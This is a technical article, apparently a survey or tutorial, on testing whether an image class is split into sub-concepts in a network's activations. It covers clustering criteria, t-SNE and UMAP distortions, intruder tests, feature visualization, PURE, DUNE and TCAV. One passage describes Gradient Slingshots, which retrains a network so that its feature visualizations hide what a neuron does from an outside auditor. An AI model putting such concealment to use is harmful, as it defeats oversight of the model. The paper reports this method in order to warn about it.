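where *L* is the likelihood of the data under the fitted mixture, *p* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of photographs. The lowest value wins. With 50 numbers per photograph, a second oval cloud of any shape and orientation adds 1,326 parameters, more than the 1,300 photographs in a typical ImageNet class. The penalty rises by about 9,500, so BIC will probably prefer one group even if there are two. Forbidding slanted clouds reduces the number of extra parameters to 101, but then a single slanted cloud may need several components.

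A mixture component isn't necessarily a separate cluster. *Inference for a Two-Component Mixture of Symmetric Distributions under Log-Concavity* (2014) examined the heights of 1,766 people in the Italian village of Campora. A two-component mixture fits the heights well, as one would expect for men and women, but the density has only one peak. Choosing the number of groups by BIC could reasonably give two, even though the heights form only one cluster by the density definition.

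The dip test checks for that valley directly. It measures the largest difference between the data's cumulative distribution and that of the closest single-peaked distribution, then compares the result with the differences found for evenly spread values. It makes no assumption about the shape of the peaks. Its main limitation is that it works in one dimension, so the analyst has to choose a direction to test.

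The dip test comes closest to the definition of a split. The other criteria are more useful for proposing numbers of groups to test. If they disagree, reporting the range of numbers is more honest than choosing the most attractive one.

### How t-SNE and UMAP distort groups

Counting the groups on a map avoids these formulas but introduces other errors. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) describes how t-SNE and UMAP can create gaps, either by turning overlapping groups into well-separated ones or by breaking a continuous group into small fragments.

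To study the first effect, Liu and colleagues sampled 500 points from two overlapping clouds and made a t-SNE map. They then gradually moved an extra point from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. Between 47 and 48 per cent of the way, its position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other. The map has a gap between the clusters because hardly any input is placed there, even though the original data contain points in between.

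The fragments appear mostly at low perplexity. Liu and colleagues calculate a "singularity score" for each point, which measures how much its position shifts when the input changes slightly. They recommend raising the perplexity until the highest scores stop falling quickly. This removes many false fragments but not every false gap. In another of their tests, t-SNE split a continuous rolled-up sheet of 1,000 points in two at a perplexity of 150.

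The maps can also put images in groups where they don't belong. Liu and colleagues gave photographs of textures to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which has no texture classes. On the map, some textures landed inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and automobiles. A second score, which measures how far a point moves after a moderate change to the input, identified many of these misplaced images, but not all.

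Bergam and colleagues explain why a t-SNE map can't show how strong a separation is. t-SNE produces the same maps when a constant is added to every squared distance between points. Suppose the squared distance is 1 within groups and 9 between them, so points in different groups are three times as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances makes the distances 31.64 and 31.76, which are almost equal, but the map stays the same. This may be helpful when irrelevant dimensions add a similar amount to every squared distance, because t-SNE can still show a real but faint separation, though not how faint it is.

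t-SNE can also hide gaps between groups. When Bergam and colleagues sampled points from two high-dimensional clouds, t-SNE correctly showed two clusters, but adding a single point at the mean of the data made the clusters disappear from the map. They chose this point to disrupt the map as much as possible, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary data cause the problem. Still, a map with one blob is weak evidence that there is only one group.

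Sizes on the map are unreliable too. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) sampled 500 points from each of two clouds, one ten times as wide as the other, and UMAP drew them at similar sizes. An analyst could easily conclude that two sub-concepts are equally varied when one covers almost identical photographs and the other a wide range. The paper's software draws an ellipse at each point to show how the map has stretched or compressed the distances there.

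### Misuse and the case for exploration

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 visual analytics papers, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They judged both methods suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for comparing distances, class separation or cluster density. Many papers used them for those comparisons anyway, and more than 40 per cent of the 136 gave no reason for their choice of projection. Five of the 12 practitioners the researchers interviewed reported difficulty choosing a final map because the results varied so much with the settings.

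Finding clusters is considered a suitable use of t-SNE and UMAP because people in an earlier user study did it best with those two methods. The study compared them with other projections, so it doesn't show that every cluster people see is real.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business used simple linear projections much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. They frequently used the resulting plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data.

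Some critics think that t-SNE and UMAP are a poor choice even for exploration. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter argue that nobody knows in advance which properties of the data a flat map will preserve, so a striking pattern may be an arbitrary distortion. To demonstrate this, they forced cell data into the shape of an elephant. By their measures of distance, the elephant preserved the data about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

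Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that distances are the wrong thing to measure. On the same data, a cell's neighbours on the t-SNE and UMAP maps predicted its type correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with less than 62 per cent for the elephant-shaped map and for a linear projection. But on every map, fewer than four of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the original space were, on average, still among its ten nearest.

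This is good evidence that real groups tend to be visible on such maps, but weaker evidence that visible groups are real, which is the question for a suspected split. Lause and colleagues advise against using the maps for further calculations and recommend checking any finding in the original data.

de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. They compare the maps to microscopes and report that maps have revealed duplicated samples, wrong labels and unexpected clusters of retracted papers. They also advise against clustering the points on a two-dimensional map. Even *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), a study of how UMAP works, warns users to validate what they find.

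The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether looking at the map does more good than harm. It probably does good for split classes, since an analyst who hasn't seen cinema interiors in a corner of the map may never think to look for them. Neither side would use the map to decide how many groups there are.

### Checks for a suspected split

A sensible order is to start with the checks that are cheap and can rule out a split early:

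1. Remove copies and near-copies of photographs, then cluster the activation vectors in the original space. If this is too slow or noisy, reduce the vectors to a moderate number of dimensions, not to two.
2. Compare the result with a simulated single group. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) extends this test to each branch of a cluster tree. *MultiK*, a tool for data about cells, tests every pair of clusters and lists a cluster as a subclass if one of the divisions that produced it is not significant.
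3. Repeat the clustering with other random seeds, samples of photographs and settings, and measure how well the results agree.
4. Test for the gap on photographs that played no part in finding the groups.
5. Look through each group for wrong labels and remaining copies, and check whether its photographs share a source, camera or date.
6. Look for the same groups in the raw pixels and in an untrained copy of the network.

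Duplicate photographs need to be removed before the other checks because they can interfere with most of them. With a minimum group size of five, as in Neural Activation Patterns, five copies of one photograph are enough to form a group. If some of the copies are among the held-out photographs, the group will appear there too.

### Measuring agreement between runs

The Rand index is the share of pairs of photographs that two clusterings treat the same way, either putting both in one group or separating them. It tends to be high when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose one run divides 1,000 photographs of caravans into 900 outside views and 100 inside views, and the next run moves 50 of the inside views into the larger group. The Rand index is still 0.90, although the smaller group has lost half its photographs.

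The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (maximum agreement − agreement expected by chance)

The index is 1 for identical groups and about 0 for unrelated ones, and here it is 0.61. Because it covers all the groups together, recording how much of each group reappears is also useful.

When drawing new samples, one should draw whole photographs rather than individual patches. Patches from the same photograph resemble each other, so splitting them between samples makes the groups look more stable than they are.

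Poor agreement is a strong reason to doubt the groups. Good agreement is only weak evidence for them, because k-means cuts an elongated cloud across its longest direction at almost the same place every time, even when the cloud has no gap.

### Testing on held-out photographs

An ordinary test for a difference between two groups is misleading if the groups were defined using the same data. For example, splitting 100 values from a single normal distribution at their mean gives two halves whose means differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, or 13 standard errors. A standard test would find a highly significant difference, even though all the values came from one group. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* describes the same mistake in biology, where researchers often cluster cells and then test whether the clusters differ.

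Repeating the same test on new photographs doesn't help, because cutting 100 new values at the same place also produces two halves with different means. The test has to measure whether there is a gap between the halves.

To test whether two groups are real, an analyst can find them in half of the photographs and draw a line through their centres, then project the other half onto the line and apply the dip test. In thousands of dimensions, k-means can find two groups in pure noise that look well separated along the line, but new photographs will fill the space between them. New photographs also reveal when the network has memorised the groups, as in the experiment with randomly divided CIFAR-10 labels.

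Chakravarti and colleagues propose another use of held-out data. Their method fits two models to half of the data, a single normal distribution and a mixture of two, then tests which model is closer to the other half. It doesn't assume that either model is correct, which suits activations. But as the heights in Campora show, a mixture can fit better even when there is no gap, so this test only complements the dip test.

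### Raw pixels and untrained networks

A group can be real even if the network hasn't learned it. Photos of bell peppers on white backgrounds already differ in their raw pixels from photos of peppers on the plant, so almost any function of the pixels would separate them.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, made activation atlases of two networks trained on MNIST, one with 20 neurons in the layer before the output and the other with 2,048. Both networks reached 99.0 per cent accuracy, but only the wide network's atlas has separate sub-clusters for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossing line.

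An atlas made from each image's pixels instead of its activations still shows clusters for the ten digits, although less clearly, but it doesn't show the sub-clusters. This suggests that the wide network makes these differences in style more prominent than they are in the pixels. The narrow network was just as accurate, so a network evidently doesn't need these sub-clusters to recognise the digits.

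An atlas of an untrained convolutional network showed no clusters, but images of similar colour were near each other, and this arrangement partly matched the class labels. A split by colour in a trained network may therefore have little to do with training.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari judged the sub-clusters by eye on UMAP maps, which could have exaggerated a faint difference in the wide network or hidden one in the pixels. A more reliable comparison would cluster the pixels, the untrained activations and the trained activations separately, without a map, and calculate the adjusted Rand index between the results. If the groups in the trained network also appear in the pixels, the network has preserved a simple difference. If they appear only after training, it is more likely that the network learned to separate them.

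### A real gap or a continuum in pieces

Gilboa and Gur-Ari also trained networks on digits shifted sideways by 0 to 27 pixels, wrapping around at the edges. On the map of the wide network, the images of each digit form a ring, and an image's position on the ring corresponds to its shift. K-means with four groups would cut such a ring into four arcs, and an analyst who looked at the average image of each arc could mistake the arcs for four kinds of that digit.

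The dip test can fail here too. If points spaced evenly around a circle are projected onto a straight line, most of them land near the two ends. The projection has two peaks, although the circle has no gap. A useful check is whether a chain of close neighbours links the two groups in the original space. A few stray photographs can connect groups that are otherwise separate, so a chain should count only if it passes through regions about as dense as the groups themselves.

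A gap between the groups may come from the sample rather than the network. Photographers may take fewer pictures of cinema façades at dusk than by day or at night. The analyst can collect photographs taken at dusk, or darken a daytime photograph in small steps, and see where the activations go. If they move steadily from one group to the other, the network represents a continuum that the data set covers only at its ends. If they stay near the daytime group and then move abruptly, the network probably separates day from night.

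A continuum can still contain useful distinctions. The difference between near and distant cars may matter for a self-driving system even if distance varies smoothly, and an analyst can choose a boundary for practical reasons. But the analyst then decides how many groups there are, as a survey designer decides how many age bands to use.

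## Naming a group and testing whether the network uses it

Suppose that "grocery store" has passed the tests for a gap and that one of its groups seems to consist of shopfronts. Three claims about this group need separate tests: that its pictures look alike to people, that "shopfront" is the right name for what they share, and that the network's answer depends on what they share. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of work on language models, similarly notes that a feature may predict the sentiment of a text, or change the sentiment of the output when a researcher alters the feature, without playing any part in the model's own decisions about sentiment.

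### Telling a group from decoys

The usual test of coherence is to show a judge several pictures from a group and one from elsewhere, and ask which is the odd one out. With five pictures in total, a judge who guesses has a 20 per cent chance of being right in each trial, and about a 1 per cent chance of being right nine or more times in 20 trials.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) describes a method that clusters pieces of images within a class. To test it, 30 people first looked for the odd one out among six images. In a second task, they had to distinguish a concept's pieces from random ones and name the concept. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person", and eight wrote "face" or "head". People can evidently recognise a group and still disagree about whether it shows a whole object or a part.

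The source of the intruder determines what the test measures. Anyone can pick out a dog among five grocery stores, even if the stores were chosen at random from their class. A test of a split should therefore use an intruder from the same class. *CRAFT* (2022) used this design with 73 participants, who looked for intruders among crops from one class, first for concepts and then for their sub-concepts. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a further test, in which people saw a crop that belonged to both a sub-concept and its parent concept and chose the group that suited it better. If they prefer the parent, the split into sub-concepts probably isn't helping.

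An even harder test would use an intruder from just across the boundary between two groups. Spotting a picture of a cinema at midnight among pictures taken at noon doesn't show that the boundary between "day" and "night" is in a sensible place.

The result of an intruder test also depends on which examples from the group are shown. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) reports that eight participants, three of them experts, found every intruder in four questions. The intruders were suitably close comparisons, since they came from another concept found in the same neuron. But the test used the pictures that matched each concept most strongly, and less typical members might have been harder to tell apart.

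This problem arose in a 2026 experiment on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that compared clusters with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Another language model, acting as judge, was given two sets of 20 text snippets. One set came from a single cluster or feature, and the other contained one snippet from each of 20 different ones. The judge correctly identified the single-source set about 97 per cent of the time for clusters and 79 per cent for autoencoder features, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

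As the write-up acknowledges, the 20 best snippets were a much smaller share of the candidates for clusters than for autoencoder features. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidate snippets, so its 20 best were the top 0.01 per cent. An autoencoder feature had only about 39 candidates, so its 20 best were half of everything that activated it. The gap between 97 and 79 per cent may therefore come from the sampling rather than from any advantage of clusters.

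*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) divides the examples that activate a feature into ten bands by activation strength and reports the judge's accuracy in each band as well as the average. An analyst can do the same with a group of photographs, using distance from the group's centre instead of activation strength. If people find the intruder only among photographs near the centre, the name should apply only to those photographs.

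Judges can also find intruders for the wrong reason. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined such trials for a model that predicts protein structure. In some trials, the position of highlighted parts revealed the intruder, which added about 0.03 to the judge's accuracy of 0.343. The opposite problem occurred in 5.8 per cent of trials, where the supposed intruder also activated the feature. This happened in 22 of one feature's 24 trials, so its low score was a very poor measure of its coherence. With photographs, crop size or image sharpness could reveal the intruder, and a picture from the "produce" group could easily contain a shopfront in the background.

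Even a fair test of coherence measures only how the pictures look to the judge. In one comparison described in the survey of language-model research, autoencoders trained on randomised models received scores similar to those for trained models in several settings. Methods that produce more coherent sets of images can also be less accurate. In *DUNE*, three vision-language models compared sets of images from different methods of dividing up the activations of DINOv2. They preferred semi-NMF, which approximates each activation as a sum of learned parts, in 78 per cent of its comparisons. But semi-NMF reproduced only 57 per cent of the variation in the activations, and using its approximations lowered classification accuracy from 84.3 to 78.3 per cent.

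### Checking the name

Two different names can fit the same group almost perfectly. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) trained a small network to distinguish cats from dogs after adding a red patch to most of the cat pictures and a blue patch to most of the dog pictures. They clustered the activations at four layers and described each image by its path, the sequence of clusters its activations fell into. Of the 4,578 images that followed one path, "dog" fits 4,526 (98.9 per cent) and "blue patch" fits 4,576 (99.96 per cent).

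Deciding between the names requires pictures that fit only one of them, such as dogs with red patches, because more pictures of the same sort would fit both. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler randomised the colours, the network's accuracy fell from 96.5 to 54 per cent, close to guessing. The experiment showed that "blue patch" was clearly the better name and that the network used the patch colour.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler studied a network trained to recognise hair colour in ordinary data, with no planted patches. They found one group of mostly dark-blond women against warm, earth-coloured backgrounds, and another of platinum-blond people against stark black or white ones. The name "dark blond" fits most of the first group, but the group also contained several brown-haired people whom the network had classified as blond, perhaps because of the background and their gender. Changing the background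 while keeping the hair the same would test that explanation.

For a transformer trained on ImageNet, Kroeger and Bindschaedler asked a language model, gpt-4o-mini, to suggest the names. It compared images from paths that matched at all but one of four chosen layers and described the difference. At the first of these layers, it distinguished "cool blue hues" from "warm red-orange tones", and at the second, clear skies from cloudy backgrounds. Asking for a contrast is sensible because a name that fits both groups doesn't help. Even so, some labels were broad or overlapped.

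A simple way to check such names is to have a second judge use them to sort new photographs without seeing the original examples. If the judge applies "clear sky" to as many photographs from one group as from the other, the name doesn't distinguish the groups, even if it describes the original examples well.

Researchers can also compare the groups with labels they have withheld from the model. Hill and colleagues did this with a concept embedding model, which learns a vector for each labelled concept and makes its final prediction from these vectors. Their method, Concept Splitting, trains a sparse autoencoder on the vectors for one concept. Each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary becomes a possible sub-concept, and the images that activate the entry receive that label. The researchers then train a second model on the original and discovered labels.

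To find out what the sub-concepts meant, Hill and colleagues compared them with a list of withheld labels, such as "the first digit is 6". They measured each match by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random image with the label scores higher on the sub-concept than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. They assigned each label to the sub-concept with the highest ROC-AUC, provided it was above 0.7.

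| Data | Model with discovered sub-concepts | Same design without them |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Simple shapes | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Birds | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Animals | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Computer-generated kitchens | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The last column is a better baseline than 0.5, because choosing the best match among many candidates raises the score on its own. The discovered sub-concepts beat that baseline on all five data sets, though only slightly for birds. This shows that the method can recover distinctions the researchers expected. But the scores leave out every sub-concept that matched nothing on the list, so they don't measure what share of the method's discoveries are meaningful.

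ImageNet has no such list of withheld labels, so Hill and colleagues asked 20 people about names generated by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When asked whether the named sub-concept was an example of its parent concept, people agreed in 67.9 per cent of cases, compared with 4.0 per cent for random words. The 67.9 per cent includes 7.3 per cent in which they answered that the two were the same, meaning the name hadn't identified a sub-concept. When asked whether an image showed the named sub-concept, they said yes in 54.8 per cent of cases and no in 38.7 per cent. They said yes for 0.9 per cent of images drawn at random from the data set.

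The names are therefore much better than random, but random images are too weak a control to show that the names describe a split within the parent class. If the parent class is "dog" and the sub-concept is "puppy", almost any photo of a dog fits "puppy" better than a random ImageNet photo does. Images of adult dogs would be a more useful control.

### Why a synthesised image can't confirm a name

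Analysts often name a region of an atlas by looking at its icon. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) shows that such images can be almost unrelated to how a network processes photographs. An icon is therefore not necessarily stronger evidence than a selection of photographs, even though it comes from the network itself.

They first altered InceptionV1 by adding a small classifier that distinguished photographs from synthesised images with 99.49 per cent accuracy, and used it as a switch. A neuron for "feather" still responded to feathers in photographs, but its synthesised image could show a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. When they altered the synthesised images for the whole last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A second technique, which needed no classifier, gave all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical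 synthesised images without changing the network's accuracy.

*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a method that needs no added circuit. It retrains the existing network so that the search for an image ends at a chosen target. The retraining changes the network's behaviour mainly on images that the search is likely to pass through, which are unlike ordinary photographs. A company could use this method to hide what a neuron does from an outside auditor who relies on synthesised images to inspect its model.

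Most analysts don't suspect sabotage, so Geirhos and colleagues' result for the unaltered InceptionV1 is more important. They synthesised images for the class neurons in the last layer and compared their activations at each earlier layer with those of photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity of two photographs of the same class, and 0 is that of photographs from different classes. The synthesised images scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, a synthesised cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity increased only in the last third.

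Atlas icons might do better, because the program matches each one to an average activation at the chosen layer rather than maximising a single neuron. But their activations in earlier layers could still be unusual. An analyst can check by running an icon through the network and comparing its activations, layer by layer, with those of photographs from the same cell.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the images with the highest and lowest activations aren't enough to predict how an arbitrary neuron responds to any other image. If a neuron responds most strongly to a picture of a shopfront and least to a picture of the sea, its response to a produce aisle could be anything in between. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that these images are usually misleading, but it supports Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use them for exploring a network and not for confirming a hypothesis.

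### Changing the photograph

The most direct way to test whether a network uses a visual feature is to add the feature to a photograph and see whether the answer changes. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* did this for pairs of similar classes. For each pair, the researchers arranged activations from left to right by which class they supported more, and looked for surprising icons at either side.

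In the comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", one icon on the scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic, and the icon's strongest attribution was to "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. The researchers tested this by adding something that resembled the icon to a photograph of a snorkeller and watching the class scores.

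The same kind of comparison led to the test in which adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark". In the last layer before the output, the activation for the shark's teeth and mouth also supported several kinds of ball, most strongly a baseball. Adding a larger baseball changed the answer to "baseball" instead.

The third comparison was less successful. Icons resembling noodles were on the "wok" side and strongly supported "carbonara", so Carter and colleagues added noodles to a photograph of a frying pan. This lowered the score for "frying pan" less than the earlier patches had lowered the scores for the original classes. The noodles were closer to the middle of the comparison, so one would expect a weaker effect. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans.

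Because a single photograph could be a lucky choice, the researchers tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two out of five images. The rate rose to about half when the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the most effective patch size for each image.

A patch can also change the network's answer by covering up the whale, so Carter and colleagues compared each patch with a patch of random noise. This control is essential, and the noise should be tried in the same corners and at the same sizes, because picking the best of several attempts makes any patch look more effective.

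The experiments show that the atlas can reveal patterns that affect a network's answers, but they cover only one model. Carter and colleagues caution that many icons don't affect the answers and that not every pair of classes yields a successful patch. Patches designed by an optimisation program are far more effective, but they don't test a person's understanding of the network in the same way.

They also show the reverse of a split, where one detector responds to several concepts. Carter and colleagues call this a "multi-use" feature. Testing a split class with patches would need a different design. For the grocery store groups, for example, one could add parked cars to photographs of produce, then record the class score and which group the activations fall in. If the activations move to the shopfront group but the score stays the same, the network detects the cars but doesn't use them much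 to recognise a grocery store.

### Tracing a group back to the previous layer

Another approach is to trace each activation back to the earlier neurons that produced it, without altering the photographs. If two groups activate the same neuron through different earlier neurons, the network probably processes them along different pathways.

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to neurons in the last hidden layer of three ResNets. For each neuron, the researchers took the 100 ImageNet test images that activated it most. For each image, they calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to that activation, multiplying activation by gradient as an atlas does for class scores. They then used k-means to divide the 100 lists of contributions into two groups.

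A small example shows why contributions can be more informative than activations. Suppose that a class score is the sum of the first two neurons in the last hidden layer and ignores the third:

| Photographs | Activations | Contributions to the score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caravans from outside, in daylight | (4, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Caravans from outside, at night | (4, 0, 9) | (4, 0, 0) | 4 |
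| Caravans from inside | (0, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 0) | 4 |

Clustering the activations would separate the night views from everything else, because the third neuron varies most. Clustering the contributions would separate inside views from outside views and group day with night. The scores alone would show neither difference. Silencing the first neuron would reduce the score of the outside views to zero but leave the inside views at 4, confirming that the groups depend on different neurons.

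Real neurons gave similar results. One neuron responded to both lipstick and boars, another to hairy dogs and mazes, and a third to badgers and to ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. In ResNet-50, dividing the images made a clear difference for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons. Most of the others seemed to respond to a single theme, so the two groups k-means returned for them had little meaning.

To compare methods, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered for the neuron and measured the distances between the crops' CLIP embeddings. Clustering by contributions gave better separated groups than clustering by activations, whether there were two, three, four or five groups, and did nearly as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2. Activations can reflect objects that are irrelevant to the neuron. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon,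 but its images also contained aeroplanes or boats, which changed the activations.

CLIP isn't ideal for grouping images, however, because it can separate images that look unrelated to people but activate a neuron through the same feature. Another neuron appeared to respond to triangular shapes, which occurred in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP put the windmills and the dogs in separate groups, although the neuron was probably detecting the same thing in both.

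The method can also miss differences within a class. Two neurons responded mainly to a single class, one to the lacewing and the other to the buckeye. For each neuron, pictures from that class had such similar contributions that they formed one group, and everything else formed the second. Because the method examines only one earlier layer, it also can't show whether two routes first separate there or have been separate since the start of the network.

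### Dividing a neuron without changing the network

*DUNE* uses the same principle but replaces k-means with HDBSCAN. It then turns each group into a new subunit of the network. If an input clearly matters more to one group, that group's subunit receives all of the input's weight. Otherwise, the subunits share the weight equally.

Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and violins, with weights of 2, 2 and 1 on its three inputs. The first input is active for dogs, the second for violins, and the third for both. Its two subunits get the weights (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0.5). For a dog with inputs (3, 0, 1), the original neuron outputs 7, and the subunits output 6.5 and 0.5. For a violin with inputs (0, 3, 1), the subunits output 0.5 and 6.5. The subunits' outputs always add up to the original output, so the rest of the network behaves as before.

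On DINOv2, the coherence score rose from 36.2 for the original neurons to 64.9 for the subunits. This score is the average similarity of the 100 images that activate a unit most, weighted by how strongly they activate it. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3 per cent, while some other methods lost up to seven percentage points. Dividing the weights at random gave much worse results, so the improvement doesn't come only from having more units.

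The researchers also tested the names. They chose one concept to describe each unit, used a separate vision-language model to estimate how strongly the concept was present in new images, and predicted the unit's activation from that estimate. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.10 for the original neurons and 0.34 for the subunits, the highest of the methods they compared. A correlation of 0.34 is still modest and accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation. The images that activate a subunit most strongly may all show dogs, even though "dog" is a poor predictor of its activation in general.

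In one test on DINOv2, HDBSCAN divided 673 of the 768 neurons. This figure isn't comparable to the few hundred out of 2,048 in ResNet-50, because the networks and clustering methods differ and the ResNet-50 figure counts only neurons for which the division visibly improved the groups.

Because the subunits are part of the network, researchers can switch them off. In the *DUNE* experiments, researchers did this in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words. For a picture with a cake, they asked the model whether there was a cake, found the subunits that most supported "yes", and suppressed them. The model's new description left out the cake but kept much of the rest of the scene. In other pictures, the model then described a pizza as a flatbread and a train as a tractor.

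The best setting scored 38.9 out of 100 across 2,960 combinations of images and objects. The score is the share of target objects that disappeared from the descriptions, multiplied by the share of other objects that remained. If the two shares were equal, each would be about 62 per cent. This was a better compromise than the researchers got with the original neurons or the autoencoders they tested, but many edits either failed to remove the object or removed others with it.

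An edit like this is stronger evidence of use than a coherent set of pictures, because it changes only the chosen part of the computation. For a split class, an analyst could suppress the subunits for shopfronts and measure the "grocery store" score separately for shopfronts and produce aisles. If the score drops only for shopfronts, the network relies on those subunits for shopfronts but not for produce aisles. If neither score changes, the shopfront information may be unimportant, or other neurons may duplicate it. Such duplication is quite possible because *DUNE* divides each neuron independently.

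## Testing whether the groups share one representation of the concept

Distant groups can still have a representation in common. Suppose that one neuron outputs 10 for outdoor photographs and 0 for indoor ones, while another outputs 3 for grocery stores and 0 for other shops. The photographs then have these activations:

| | Grocery store | Other shop |
|---|---|---|
| From outside | (10, 3) | (10, 0) |
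| From inside | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |

The two groups of grocery stores are 10 apart, and each is only 3 away from other shops. A clustering algorithm would separate outside from inside, so the class would look split. But the second neuron responds identically to both groups, so it could be a shared representation of a grocery store.

In the last layer before the output, the groups share one region of activation space if the network assigns them to the same class. Each class score there is a linear function of the activations, so it changes at a constant rate along the line between any two activation vectors. A class that has the highest score at both ends therefore has the highest score everywhere in between. If the network recognises both shopfronts and produce aisles as "grocery store", their activations lie in one connected region, even if earlier layers handled them very differently. Tests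 on earlier layers, encoders trained without the label, or concepts that aren't labels, such as "striped", are more informative.

### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector, the standard way to look for a concept in a layer. The user collects photographs that show the concept, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept.

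To test whether the concept matters for a class, the method calculates how the class's logit would change if a photograph's activation moved slightly along *v*:

*S* = *v* · ∇ₕ logit꜀

This is the attribution formula from the atlas, with *v* in place of the activation. If *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1), *S* is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more of the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") score is the share of photographs in the class for which *S* is positive. Kim and colleagues found, as expected, that stripes matter for "zebra" and red for "fire engine".

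Even a random set of photographs produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time. They keep a concept only if its average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5.

This test can discard a concept that has opposite effects on two groups. If "fruit" raises the "grocery store" logit for 600 interiors and lowers it for 600 shopfronts, the TCAV score is 0.5, the same as for a meaningless vector. Calculating the TCAV score separately for each group gives 1 for the interiors and 0 for the shopfronts. Separate scores only help in layers where the gradient varies between photographs. In the last layer before the output, the gradient of the logit is the same for every photograph, so both groups get the same TCAV score.

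The vectors also vary by chance. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that under mild conditions their variance is inversely proportional to the number of random photographs. The TCAV score doesn't always become stable in the same way, because if *S* is close to zero for some photographs, a tiny change in the vector can flip its sign. They recommend using many random photographs to get a stable vector, but averaging several runs to get a stable score. They also recommend computing the vector without a classifier, by subtracting the mean activation of the random photographs from that of the concept photographs.

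An analyst who fits one vector to shopfronts and another to interiors should also fit two vectors to different samples of shopfronts. If those two differ almost as much as the first pair, the difference between the groups is weak evidence that the model represents them separately.

### What a pooled vector hides

A vector fitted to both groups together can seem to work well even if the groups have no direction in common. Suppose the concept moves the activations of two equally common groups by the same distance, but in directions separated by an angle *θ*. The average of the two movements has a cosine similarity of cos(*θ*/2) with each of them, which is 0.87 at 60 degrees and 0.71 at 90 degrees. At 180 degrees the movements cancel and the average is zero.

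The most misleading case is when the two groups are represented at right angles. Suppose one neuron outputs 2 for grocery shopfronts, another outputs 2 for grocery interiors, and both output 0 otherwise. A linear classifier that adds the two outputs and sets a threshold of 1 classifies every photograph correctly. But a classifier trained only on shopfronts would rely on the shopfront neuron and miss every interior.

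Training a vector on one group and testing it on the other is a better test of whether the groups share a representation than training one vector on both. High accuracy for the combined vector is not evidence of a shared representation, because it may average two different ones. Fitting a separate vector to each photograph, as local concept embeddings do, also avoids this averaging.

### Concept activation regions

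If the directions cancel, a linear classifier fails even when the network clearly distinguishes examples with the concept from examples without it. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates this with tigers, zebras, lions and cows. A network that classifies the four animals successfully has to separate them, but it is never trained on the label "striped", so its training doesn't require tigers and zebras to be on the same side of a straight boundary.

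For example, the animals could be at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but not tigers and zebras from lions and cows, so the best linear classifier for "striped" gets only three of the four right. The striped and unstriped animals also have the same mean, (0, 0), so subtracting one mean from the other gives the zero vector.

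Crabbé and van der Schaar allow a concept to occupy several clusters, provided that activations close to each other mostly agree on whether the concept is present. They define the concept density at a point *h* as

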